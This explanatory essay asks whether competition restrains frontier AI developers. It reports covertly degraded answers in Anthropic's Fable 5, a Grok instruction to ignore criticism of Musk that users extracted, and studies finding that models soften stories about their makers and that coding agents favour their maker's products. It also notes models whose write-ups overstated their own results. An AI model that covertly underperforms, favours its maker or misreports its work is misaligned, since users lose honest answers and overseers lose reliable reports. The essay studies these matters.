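Press accounts disagree about which answers were affected. Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* said Fable 5 quietly passed requests to a lesser model. Stimson Center also described a silent switch of models, and said it applied to distillation. Simon Willison (2026) preserved the original wording in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, and it contradicts both accounts. The hidden safeguards covered requests "targeting frontier LLM development" (an LLM is a large language model). The examples were building pretraining pipelines, building the infrastructure to train a model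 across many machines, and designing machine-learning chips. Blocks on distillation, like those on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, were visible from the start.

Fable 5 answered the hidden cases itself, but less well, instead of handing them to another model. The card listed three possible ways to weaken the answers: altering the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity while it ran, and applying a small amount of extra training. Anthropic expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It also reported that early prototypes had caused repeated failures of reasoning.

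Anthropic said it was worried about speeding up other developers that might lack adequate safeguards, and its terms already forbade using Claude to build competing models. In a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026), the company said it kept the safeguards invisible because users can probe visible ones, which therefore have to be robust and take longer to build. Invisible safeguards could be narrower and ready sooner. This makes sense as engineering, but a customer paying for the best available answer was getting a deliberately worse one without being told.

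Protests began within hours, and Goldman found that the critics came from both sides of the usual arguments about AI safety. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the covert loss of access appalling. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy added support to the theory that safety talk is an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard, of the research group fast.ai, pointed out that Anthropic was still letting itself use its best model for frontier research. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped lead Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, also objected.

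By 10 June Anthropic had apologised and promised to make the safeguards visible, and it amended the system card on 11 June. Flagged requests would now go openly to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and software developers would receive a reason for each refusal. In Hirschman's terms, the pressure came almost entirely from voice (complaints) rather than exit (customers leaving). Anthropic gave way before anyone could have counted the cancelled subscriptions, though it presumably considered the possibility of exit.

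The restriction itself is still in place. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, which also covers the newer Fable 5.1 and 5.2, lists distributed training infrastructure, chip design and low-level code for certain non-standard chips among the restricted subjects. Those requests now go to Claude Opus 5. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, warns that harmless machine learning work can also trigger the block. Customers pay for these refusals even when they receive no output. Anthropic says the charge discourages large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards, and that it has measured few false alarms in this category.

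*After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company gave two reasons for keeping the restriction. The first was national security, particularly the wish to keep foreign adversaries from improving their chips. The second was its terms of service, which ban building competing models. The company described this ban as standard across the industry. If so, leaving over the ban does customers little good, because they will find a similar one at the next company. A rival that bans the work in its terms but does not block it would still be more useful to them.

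The hidden version met all four conditions reasonably well. The customers it harmed could move to another strong model, and they learned about it on the first day because Anthropic disclosed it. Otherwise, someone would have had to notice that about three in every 10,000 requests were getting weaker answers, and then rule out normal variation in the model's answers. One firm, SemiAnalysis, did say that Fable 5 was degrading its work on running models efficiently, as The Next Web reported. Without a published policy to connect them to, a single firm's bad results would have been easy to explain away.

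The two-day correction is good evidence that customers and critics can punish an abuse they know about. It is much weaker evidence about secret abuse, and companies may unfortunately have learned from it that secrecy is safer. Anthropic was open about its policy and got two days of very bad press. A company that adopted the same policy but left it out of the system card might have avoided the criticism.

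### Windsurf loses access to Claude

A year earlier, Anthropic had used its control over access to Claude against a customer. Windsurf sold a popular programming tool that ran on models from several developers, and many of its users wanted Claude. In the spring of 2025, news reports said OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf for around $3 billion. On 3 June, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced that Anthropic was cutting off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models, with less than five days' notice.

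Windsurf noticed at once when Anthropic cut its access to Claude, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan openly explained why. He said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that Anthropic was short of computing power and preferred to serve lasting partners. That is a normal commercial judgement, since few companies would want to supply a business that their main competitor was about to own. The short notice is harder to defend, because it left Windsurf's customers, who had no part in the deal, to cope with the disruption.

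Market discipline worked against Windsurf, the victim in this case. Programmers who wanted Claude had good reason to leave Windsurf for another tool or to buy from Anthropic directly. Windsurf offered a discount on Google's Gemini and let users connect their own Claude accounts, which was less convenient. Anthropic does not seem to have suffered. Its annualised revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion in August.

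Windsurf got Claude back after about six weeks. The OpenAI deal had collapsed in July and the AI company Cognition had bought Windsurf a few days later, so Anthropic no longer had to worry about supplying a competitor's subsidiary. Customer pressure had little to do with the reversal, and Anthropic remained free to cut off other customers. Any firm that builds on a developer's model runs this risk if it might one day compete with the developer or be bought by one of the developer's rivals.

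The hypothetical legal-software firm with the delayed model would be worse off than Windsurf, which knew what was happening and could say so publicly.

### Grok's instruction about its owner

In February 2025, within about a week of Grok 3's launch, users got the chatbot to show its system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before each conversation. The prompt included an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Musk owns xAI, which develops Grok, and had promoted the chatbot as truth-seeking.

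Igor Babuschkin, then the company's head of engineering, confirmed the change and blamed it on a new employee who had not asked for approval. He said xAI reversed it as soon as users pointed it out. The correction took hours or days, even faster than Anthropic's. People who dislike a chatbot's answers can also switch to a competing one for free, so conditions for market discipline were about as favorable as they could be.

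But users found the bias only because it happened to be in a plain English sentence that they could get the model to repeat. If xAI had trained the same preference into the model's parameters, there would have been no such sentence to find.

The fix also covered only that sentence. In July 2025, users noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering questions about Israel and Gaza. The company changed its instructions again within days. It had started publishing Grok's system prompts after a separate unauthorised change in May, which made later edits of the same kind easier to spot. But a published prompt does not reveal what a developer has done in training.

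### Grok's sexualised images

The harm was far worse in the winter of 2025–26, and most of the victims were not customers in any relevant sense. From late December, users of X, xAI's social network, asked Grok to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them undressed or in sexual poses. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

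Customers committed this misuse, but xAI was at fault too. It had released an image editor that would carry out such requests and post the results publicly, and it left the tool running after people complained.

Victims and journalists could see the abuse because it was happening in open replies on X. Customers could easily switch to one of many alternatives, but they had no reason to. The users who made the images were getting what they asked for, and the women in the photographs were not subscribers who could cancel. The company first responded on 9 January by limiting image generation on X to paying subscribers, which cut off many of the people abusing the tool but not those who paid.

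Governments had started to act by then. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and California's attorney general announced one on 14 January. The same day, X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. The European Commission opened proceedings on 26 January. In early February, Reuters reporters found that Grok still produced such images in many of their tests, even when they told it the person had not consented.

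The effects of bad publicity and regulation are hard to separate because both came within the same two weeks, but the order of events suggests that the regulators mattered more. After more than a week of growing public outrage, xAI still chose to keep the feature for subscribers. It imposed the broader restriction only after two countries had blocked the product and others had opened investigations.

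The four cases compare with the four conditions as follows:

| Case | Abuse seen? | Victim a customer? | Comparable rival? | Cheap to switch? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5's hidden safeguards | Yes, because Anthropic disclosed them | Yes | Yes, but Anthropic says bans on competing models are standard | For most users |
| Windsurf's loss of access | Yes, immediately | Yes | Partly, as many users wanted Claude specifically | Easier for Windsurf's users than for Windsurf |
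| Grok's instruction | Yes, users extracted the prompt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grok's images | Yes, in public posts | Mostly not | Yes | Yes, but the users responsible had no wish to |

The first column makes detection look easier than it is, because a list of known cases cannot include abuses that nobody noticed. One way to correct for this is to test models systematically for behaviour that benefits the companies that made them.

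### Do models favour their makers?

Finke and Casper (2026) ran the most direct test in *Corporate Loyalty*. They collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies, used 25 differently worded prompts to have 21 of those companies' models discuss them, and scored how favorable each answer was. They then tested whether a company's models were more favorable to their own maker than to the others, compared with how other companies' models treated the same firms. A model that was equally favorable to every company would not count as biased. The researchers had registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to go looking for a striking result afterwards.

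Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI all played down their own makers' controversies, and this is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.00001). The researchers found no such evidence for Google, Meta or Alibaba. The Alibaba result is less informative because the search process found only two suitable stories and the researchers had to add ten by hand.

The effect is modest. On a scale where 1 would mean that a company's models were entirely favorable about it and entirely unfavorable about everyone else, xAI's models scored 0.15. But no usable product could score close to 1, so Finke and Casper think the number understates the bias. They gave Claude Opus 4.7 a post by a customer who had waited more than a month for Anthropic to fix a billing problem. They asked what the customer should do differently, and in one of the more extreme answers, the model advised keeping the subscription.

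Nobody reading that answer would suspect anything, since it is reasonable advice. The pattern appears only when researchers compare thousands of answers, which an ordinary customer will never do. The pattern also makes the first condition harder to meet. People increasingly get news from chatbots, and a chatbot that softens stories about its maker makes customers a little less likely to learn of an abuse that should drive them away.

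Finke and Casper leave open whether developers trained this behaviour in deliberately or caused it by accident, or whether it arose in some other way. Accident seems quite possible, because a company's training material probably contains a lot of text explaining its own point of view, and a model could absorb that without anyone intending the model to defend the company.

Other tests have given mixed results. In one experiment, *Value Leakage* (2026) showed models a post about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people in all areas, and asked how likely language models were to achieve it by 2035, varying which company the post tagged. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 did not change their estimates when the post tagged OpenAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave an estimate about 3.9% lower when it tagged Google. These results count against the idea that models favour their makers in everything,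 but they do not contradict *Corporate Loyalty*, because a model could make neutral forecasts and still be lenient about its maker's scandals.

An outside tester who uses only an API, the connection through which software calls a model directly, could miss a bias that people encounter every day in the chatbot. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models overwhelmingly matched positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives, but that this preference vanished when the researchers used an API. Models reached through the API often seemed unable to identify themselves. When the researchers told one model that it was another, it favored the identity they had assigned.

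Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* found a similar gap in coding agents, where it matters more commercially. The researchers gave 25 programming tasks to Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Each task required calling an AI model, and the agents could choose which company's to use. Claude Code, running Opus 4.6, picked Anthropic's software more than 80% of the time. Codex, running GPT-5.3, picked OpenAI's essentially every time.

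Then the researchers gave each agent made-up benchmark figures showing that the competitor's product was better. Codex mostly switched, but Claude Code stuck with Anthropic 88% of the time. When the researchers ran the same Claude model through the API, without the Claude Code product around it, the figure fell to 16%. The pattern held when agents had to choose a model to act as judge in areas such as contract arbitration and clinical trials. Even when the prompt recommended a competitor, Claude Code chose Claude 92% of the time, compared with 7% through the API.

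Free Systems traced the difference in the programming tasks largely to Claude Code's description of a built-in skill for working with Anthropic's software. The description explained when to use the skill and did not tell the agent to prefer Anthropic, but the model treated it as a reason to choose Anthropic's product. The agents showed no meaningful favouritism when they graded code that the researchers had labelled as their own company's, so the bias was not general.

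There is little wrong with a software company promoting its own products, and some Claude Code customers probably expect it to use Claude. But customers can easily miss a coding agent's choice of model, and those choices add up. A business that lets a coding agent write its software for a year may end up with calls to one developer's models in hundreds of places, most of which nobody at the business chose. If the business later wants to leave because of something that developer does, switching will be slower and more expensive than it would have been at the start.

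## How close are the rivals, and could one company pull far ahead?

Rivals can restrain a developer, or help its victims defend themselves, only if their models are nearly as good as the developer's. At the end of 2026, the leading developers' models are very close in capability, at least the ones they sell.

### The market in late 2026

On Artificial Analysis's index, Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first in September, with Meta five points behind. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its late October ranking, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tied for first (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, the same as Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 had shared first place on Artificial Analysis's index only a month earlier, so Google was probably weeks or a few months behind.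 Both rankings predate the models released in November.

The two leaders also tied on a test of ordinary office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff do, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each scored 65% on average.

Leads used to last longer. In Epoch AI's table of record holders, OpenAI's GPT-4 held the top score from 14 March 2023 until 29 February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it by a third of a point. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each held the record within the next seven months. The July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) still listed GPT-4's run as the longest. The scores are rough estimates, and GPT-4's score of 126 has an error range of about 121 to 130, so a lead of a point or two means very little.

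Anthropic leads on revenue, with about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 against OpenAI's $10 billion, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Both had grown by almost half in three months. The true gap may be smaller, because Anthropic includes cloud companies' sales of its models, while OpenAI counts only its own share in some of those channels (凤凰网, *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元*, 2026). OpenAI also has a consumer business with 1.2 billion weekly users, nearly 100 million of whom pay (孙, *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿*, 2026).

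The order among business customers changed within months. Ramp, which sells expense-management software, tracks which AI companies its clients pay. In January, 35.9% of them paid OpenAI, 19.5% paid Anthropic and 4.5% paid Google, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026). By April, Anthropic led OpenAI by 34.4% to 32.3%, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). The Decoder, an AI news site, points out that Ramp counts any firm that pays, however little, and that its clients are mostly American. The method may also understate Google's share, since many firms get its models bundled with office software. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* warns against treating Anthropic as the definitive leader and mentions frequent outages.

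Anthropic's gain of 15 percentage points in three months shows that a rival can win business customers quickly, but it is weaker evidence that customers leave their existing provider. OpenAI lost less than four points over the same period, so relatively few of Anthropic's new customers seem to have dropped OpenAI. Kharazian found in *Anthropic's breakout month* that 16% of businesses paid both companies in January, twice the share of a year earlier. These businesses are well placed to punish a developer because they already have an account with its rival.

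Open-weight models are further behind. Mantell and Stewart reported that the best of them scored about the same on cybersecurity as the top closed models of six or seven months earlier. Open-weight models are cheap, but in July Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* found that the leading companies had not visibly lost business customers to Chinese models or made broad price cuts. In November, The Straits Times attributed OpenAI's recovery partly to aggressive price cuts, so price competition has probably increased since July.

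### Is AI a natural monopoly?

Economists call a market a natural monopoly if one firm can supply it at a lower total cost than two. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and one cent per answer to run. A single developer that sells 100 billion answers has an average cost of two cents per answer. If two developers each train such a model and sell half the answers, their average cost is three cents. Whichever developer gets bigger can undercut the other, win more customers and lower its average cost further.

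In 2023, when OpenAI was the clear leader, Vipra and Korinek's *Market concentration implications of foundation models* suggested that the most capable models fit this pattern, because training was very expensive while each use cost little. Talent, data and computing power were also scarce, and whoever came first had an advantage. Vipra and Korinek thought market discipline was likely to be weak, so they wanted regulators to hold the leading developers to standards of safety, privacy and reliability, somewhat as regulators do with public utilities.

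A little over a year later, the same two economists, Korinek and Vipra (2024), described fierce competition in *Concentrating Intelligence*. They counted 16 developers with models better than the original GPT-4. On a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers, OpenAI's top-ranked model had only about a 58% chance of beating Anthropic's, which ranked fourth. Musk's xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Prices barely covered the cost of running the models. This is close to what economists call Bertrand competition, in which firms with near-identical products undercut each other until none earns a margin.

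Korinek and Vipra still thought that economies of scale might concentrate the market later. Their two papers are a good reason not to draw strong conclusions from the state of the market in any one year, whether OpenAI's lead in 2023 or the close race of 2026.

In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, an essay for the Minnesota Law Review, Goldstein and Salib (2026) expect competition to last, mainly because training the world's best model is very expensive but matching it six months later is cheap. OpenAI spent more than $100 million on training GPT-4. In late 2024 DeepSeek reported training a better model, V3, for just over $5 million. Critics objected that DeepSeek's figure left out the research that made such cheap training possible. Goldstein and Salib reply that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too. One estimate is that training costs halve every eight months. If the cost of laying railway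 track had fallen that fast, they argue, a competitor could have built a second railway a few years after the first opened, for much less, and competed on price.

They also doubt that a large user base gives a developer a growing advantage, as it does a social network. Models used to improve mainly by learning from more text, so data from users seemed valuable. Today the most important method is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems with checkable answers and training strengthens whatever led to the correct ones. This depends more on good problems than on having many users. The products also differ enough that some customers will want more than one, which fits Ramp's finding about firms that pay both leaders.

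Goldstein and Salib are less convincing on fixed costs. They compare a training cost of perhaps $1 billion with the more than $13 billion that OpenAI expected to earn in 2025, and conclude that the cost does not keep competitors out. But a frontier developer also pays for researchers, failed experiments and work on the next model, and these costs don't depend on how many customers it has either. OpenAI made an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than its revenue. Goldstein and Salib attribute such losses mostly to investment in research and growth. They are probably right, but a newcomer would have to make similar investments to reach the frontier.

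Fast followers also protect customers better than they protect anyone else. A free model that is six months behind limits how much a developer can overcharge, but it doesn't help a drug maker whose file server the developer broke into six months earlier, using an ability no other model had. Followers may also depend on the leader's products. Distillation, for example, requires access to the model being copied, so a developer that kept its best model in-house would be harder to catch up with.

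A competitive market could still contain extremely powerful companies. Goldstein and Salib sketch one scenario for 2045 in which four AI companies each have $10 trillion in annual revenue and profit margins of about 1%. None can set prices, but Goldstein and Salib still describe them as immensely powerful.

### Diminishing returns to scale

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, offer a mathematical reason to expect the gap between rich and poor developers to close. They start from a formula that other researchers had fitted to real models:

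*L* = 1070 × *C*^(−0.155) + 1.7

*L* is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, and *C* is the number of computing operations used in training. The loss never falls below 1.7, however much computing is used. Each tenfold increase in computing removes about 30% of the remaining loss above 1.7, so each increase lowers the loss by less than the one before.

Gundlach and colleagues compare a leader whose spending grows about 3.6-fold a year with a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000. Better chips and algorithms help both. The leader pulls away at first, but the gap begins to shrink after about three years because the leader's spending brings diminishing returns. With an older version of the formula, the gap begins to shrink after about ten years.

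Real models only partly fit this. Models that were cheap to run quickly caught up with the best ones on a standard test. For models that were cheap to train, the data were inconclusive, and the gap may even have been growing.

The formula also describes models that learn to imitate human text, and Gundlach and colleagues are unsure whether it holds for reinforcement learning. Goldstein and Salib rely on reinforcement learning to dismiss the advantage of a large user base, so the two arguments for lasting competition are hard to combine. Gundlach and colleagues also warn that a small difference in ability can decide who wins a contest. Hacking is that kind of contest, since the attacker needs only one flaw that the defender's model missed.

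Even if the gap eventually closes, it may be wide for some years first. Gundlach and colleagues call this period a "governance window". Rules can then focus on a few large developers, but those developers can use the time to accumulate power.

### How a lead of months could become decisive

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote *Could a company overpower nations?*, agrees that the race is close. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of each other for the last couple of years. But Cotra worries that a lead of a few months may soon matter much more. Once AI does most of the work of AI research, the leader's models will help build better models, which will do research even faster. A company with a small lead at that point could soon have AI vastly more powerful than its rivals' AI.

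If one company pulled far ahead, its rivals' models would be of little use for defense, and a government might have to rely on Claude to protect it from Claude. The company could also refuse to sell its best models and use them to develop weapons that threaten the US military. Cotra thinks there is a good chance of a runaway lead, but stresses that it depends on how quickly AI speeds up research. It would be difficult to deliberately keep several companies level, and Cotra's preferred remedies, such as making companies sell any model they use internally, would need an outside body to check compliance.

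Some arithmetic shows how much depends on the speed-up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon": the length of task, in a skilled person's working time, that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. Suppose the leader's progress becomes *s* times faster, and a rival takes *m* months to reach the point where the speed-up began. By then, the leader's model can handle tasks that are longer by a factor of

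2^(*s* × *m* / 3.6)

| Speed of the leader's progress | Rival three months behind | Rival six months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| Twice normal | 3.2 | 10 |
| Three times normal | 5.7 | 32 |
| Ten times normal | about 320 | about 100,000 |

The best public models now have a time horizon of about 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. A model with 1.8 times that horizon would reach about 48 hours, a useful but hardly decisive advantage, while one with 320 times that horizon would reach more than four years of full-time work.

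These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. In this example, the rival gets no speed-up until it reaches the same point, but in practice its models would already be helping its researchers. Nobody knows whether the trend would hold for tasks that take people years, and a model that can do tasks 320 times as long is not 320 times as powerful. But with normal progress even a six-month lead is modest, so the argument for a runaway lead depends on a large speed-up.

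### How much is AI speeding up AI research?

AI development has probably begun to speed up. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR unusual access. According to the summary in Mowshowitz (2026), *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, capabilities were advancing roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and AI's own work probably explained most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. At twice the normal speed, a three-month lead in the table amounts to a factor of 3.2. That may be too high, because the 3.6-month doubling time is recent and probably already includes some of the speed-up.

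OpenAI has reported something similar. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol followed rather vague instructions to post-train a smaller model. Post-training is the later stage of training that refines a model's abilities and behaviour.

A runaway lead would probably also require AI to invent new methods, and the results on that are much weaker. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, started from a technique that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. They asked models that had never seen the technique to find an equally large improvement, and let them run experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing. In the full report of the same title, Owen (2026) gives GPT-5.6 Sol's best result as 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5's as 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.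 Two newer models did better but still fell short, even though they already knew of the method. The test covered only one technique, so it doesn't show that models can't invent others.

Other tests have found the same weakness. *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes Princeton's CRUX project, in which AI agents wrote papers on unpublished research questions and the scientists who had worked on those questions rejected the papers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR asked models to design new evaluations and its staff considered none of them useful.

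Models seem to be much better at carrying out research than at deciding what research is worth doing. AISI's *Technical primer*, published on 30 November, describes people as still setting research priorities and judging which results to pursue. This limits the speed-up. If people still have to do a fifth of the original work at their old pace, research can go at most five times as fast, even if AI does the rest instantly. For a tenfold speed-up, people's share of the original work would have to fall below a tenth. That may not be far off, since Anthropic says, according to The Decoder, that people make only a single-digit percentage of decisions about the direction of the work. But those few decisions may be the most important ones, and Anthropic also said that AI could not yet design its successor without human help.

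The evidence fits a twofold or threefold speed-up much better than a tenfold one. At that rate, a company three months ahead would have a real advantage, but its rivals could still compete. This could change quickly, because the same evidence gives little reason to think AI's share of the research has stopped growing.

### Why public rankings may not show who leads

The rankings compare models that outsiders can test, which may not include a developer's best model. Anthropic's staff, for example, were widely using Mythos Preview 105 days before the public got a model of its class. At METR's rate, that is almost one doubling. Anyone who judged Anthropic by its generally available models in the spring of 2026 would have underestimated it by about the usual gap between the leading companies.

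Other developers have unreleased models too, and some wait longer than others to release them. If two companies' released models tie for first place, one company may still have a much better unreleased model. The company in third place may even have the best model overall.

A developer that got far ahead would have good reasons to keep quiet about it. Selling the model would let competitors study it and train their own models on its outputs, and would take computing power away from research. The rankings are therefore least reliable when a company has a large lead and keeps its best model to itself, which is the situation Cotra fears.

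Inspecting a company from inside can help, but Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's assessment. METR could publish its main conclusions, though Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers move faster. That is plausible, but some of the same information might have shown outsiders how far ahead Anthropic was. Even with the full evidence, METR and Anthropic's own researchers remained quite uncertain how to interpret it.

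## Does competition push companies to take more risk?

Competition gives customers alternatives, but it also gives developers a reason to hurry. Suppose a company discovers just before a planned release that its new model sometimes hides its mistakes, and that fixing this would take two months. With no serious competitor, the company loses two months of sales by waiting. If a rival is about to launch a similar model, the company could lose customers for much longer, and it may decide that the problem is tolerable.

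This objection to relying on competition is mostly about recklessness. Competition might stop a developer from cheating its customers but also make it more careless about harming other people.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turns the argument into a mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is a random number between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins.

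Only the winner's precautions matter. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

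In an example with two teams, *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, team A happens to have a capability of 1.5 and team B has 1.1. How careful they are depends on what they know.

If neither team knows any capabilities, including its own, both choose complete safety. Cutting safety by 0.1 would raise a team's chance of winning by about 5 percentage points. But the team would have won half the time anyway, and the extra 10% risk of disaster in those cases lowers its chance of a safe win by about 5 points, so it gains nothing overall. In general, with *n* teams, each chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1.

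If each team knows only its own capability, then with these values each team sets its safety level at half its capability in equilibrium. Team A chooses a safety level of 0.75, wins, and has a 25% chance of causing a disaster.

If each team knows both teams' capabilities, A can work out exactly how fast it has to go. With a safety level of 0.4 it scores 1.1, which B could match only by taking no precautions and making a disaster certain. A therefore settles on 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60%. In general, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by *e*. Team A would also have won if both teams had been completely safe, so the race added the 60% risk without changing the winner.

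The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* also give the average risk over all the capabilities the teams might have, again with *µ* = 2:

| What the teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger, except when skill matters much more than corner-cutting and teams know only their own capability. With *µ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams cut corners in that situation, and a weak team is less likely to beat four other teams than to beat one.

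Armstrong and colleagues were more surprised by the effect of information. The teams in their model are always safest when none knows any team's capability, including its own. If enmity between them is strong, they are most dangerous when every team's capability is known to all. This is a problem for anyone who wants developers to be more open about their progress. But a company that tests its models can hardly avoid learning its own capability, so the safest case is not a realistic option.

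The leading developers of late 2026 are roughly level and can look up each other's benchmark scores. Their situation is closest to the case where everyone's capability is known and the lead is tiny, for which the formula predicts almost no precautions. That prediction is clearly too pessimistic, since Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in a close race. The model has a single prize and leaves out customers, courts and second chances. But it is too optimistic in one respect, because it assumes every team suffers the full harm of a disaster, while much of the harm a real company causes can fall on outsiders.

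*To Regulate or Not* (2020), by The Anh Han and colleagues, models developers who race over many rounds, copy strategies that have paid off, and risk setbacks or penalties if they are careless. In the model, developers who ignore safety win when the prize is close. But what suits each developer conflicts with what suits society only for some combinations of risk and timing, and in a long race society would sometimes gain from more risk-taking. The effect of competition therefore depends heavily on how near developers think the prize is, and several real AI developers think it is very near.

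### Lenient car inspections

There haven't been enough AI races to test these theoretical models, so the best evidence comes from other industries. Car inspections are a good first example because an inspector can please a customer by passing a car that should fail.

In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages cannot compete on price, and most of them also do repairs, which are worth far more than the test. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), Bennett, Pierce and colleagues analysed about 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities from 2007 to 2010. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the next year.

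Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points, or slightly more after controlling for the age, model and mileage of the cars. The average pass rate was 93%, so with each additional competitor, about one in every 100 cars that would have failed passed instead.

This correlation could have innocent causes, such as better-kept cars in busy districts, so Bennett and colleagues checked it in several ways. Facilities that tested only their own fleets, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when other facilities were nearby. The effect was concentrated among cars built before 2001, whose tests were easier to fake. New garages, which badly needed customers, responded to competition much more strongly than established ones. Together, these results make deliberate leniency by far the most likely explanation.

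The effect is much larger where competition is new. *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets* (Barahona, Montero and Skorin, 2026) studies car inspections in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may operate in each area. It let more firms into 13 markets. The study uses over 15 million inspections of older cars to compare results for the same cars and firms before and after a competitor arrived. The share of cars passing the whole inspection rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The share passing the emissions test rose by about 5 points from a base of 90%, so stations turned away about half as many polluting cars as before. Nearby monitors recorded about 20% more air pollution.

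Pass rates started to rise two quarters before the competitor opened, apparently because stations wanted a reputation for being easy. The increase was largest where a monopoly ended, and further competitors added little. This would explain the small effect in New York, where most garages already had plenty of competition. When Barahona and colleagues applied the New York method to Santiago, which has several competing firms, they found almost no effect there either.

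Their theory also implies that an extra competitor doesn't always increase misconduct. With two firms, either both are honest or both are lenient, because one firm's leniency makes the other's more worthwhile. With many firms, further competition may reduce misconduct, and the data give this some support. If AI works the same way, having two close rivals instead of one dominant company would cause most of the harm, and adding a fourth or fifth company would matter much less.

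### Credit ratings after Fitch's growth

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a company is to repay its debts. The company pays for the rating, and investors use it for free. For decades two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P), dominated the business. Then a competitor, Fitch, increased its share of corporate bond ratings in the typical industry from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007.

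*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) compares industries where the rating agency Fitch grew faster with those where it grew more slowly. Where Fitch had a larger share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and those ratings were worse at explaining bond prices and predicting default. In one estimate, when Fitch's share was low, companies with risky ratings were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with safe ratings, compared with only 2.2 times as likely when its share was high.

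Becker and Milbourn think the most likely reason is that a good reputation had become less valuable. An agency that gives an honest but unwelcome rating may lose a fee now, but it protects the reputation that will earn it fees for years. If competitors will take much of that future business anyway, the agency gains less by being honest. Bond defaults are also rare and often happen years after the rating, so an agency can be too generous for a long time before anyone can prove it.

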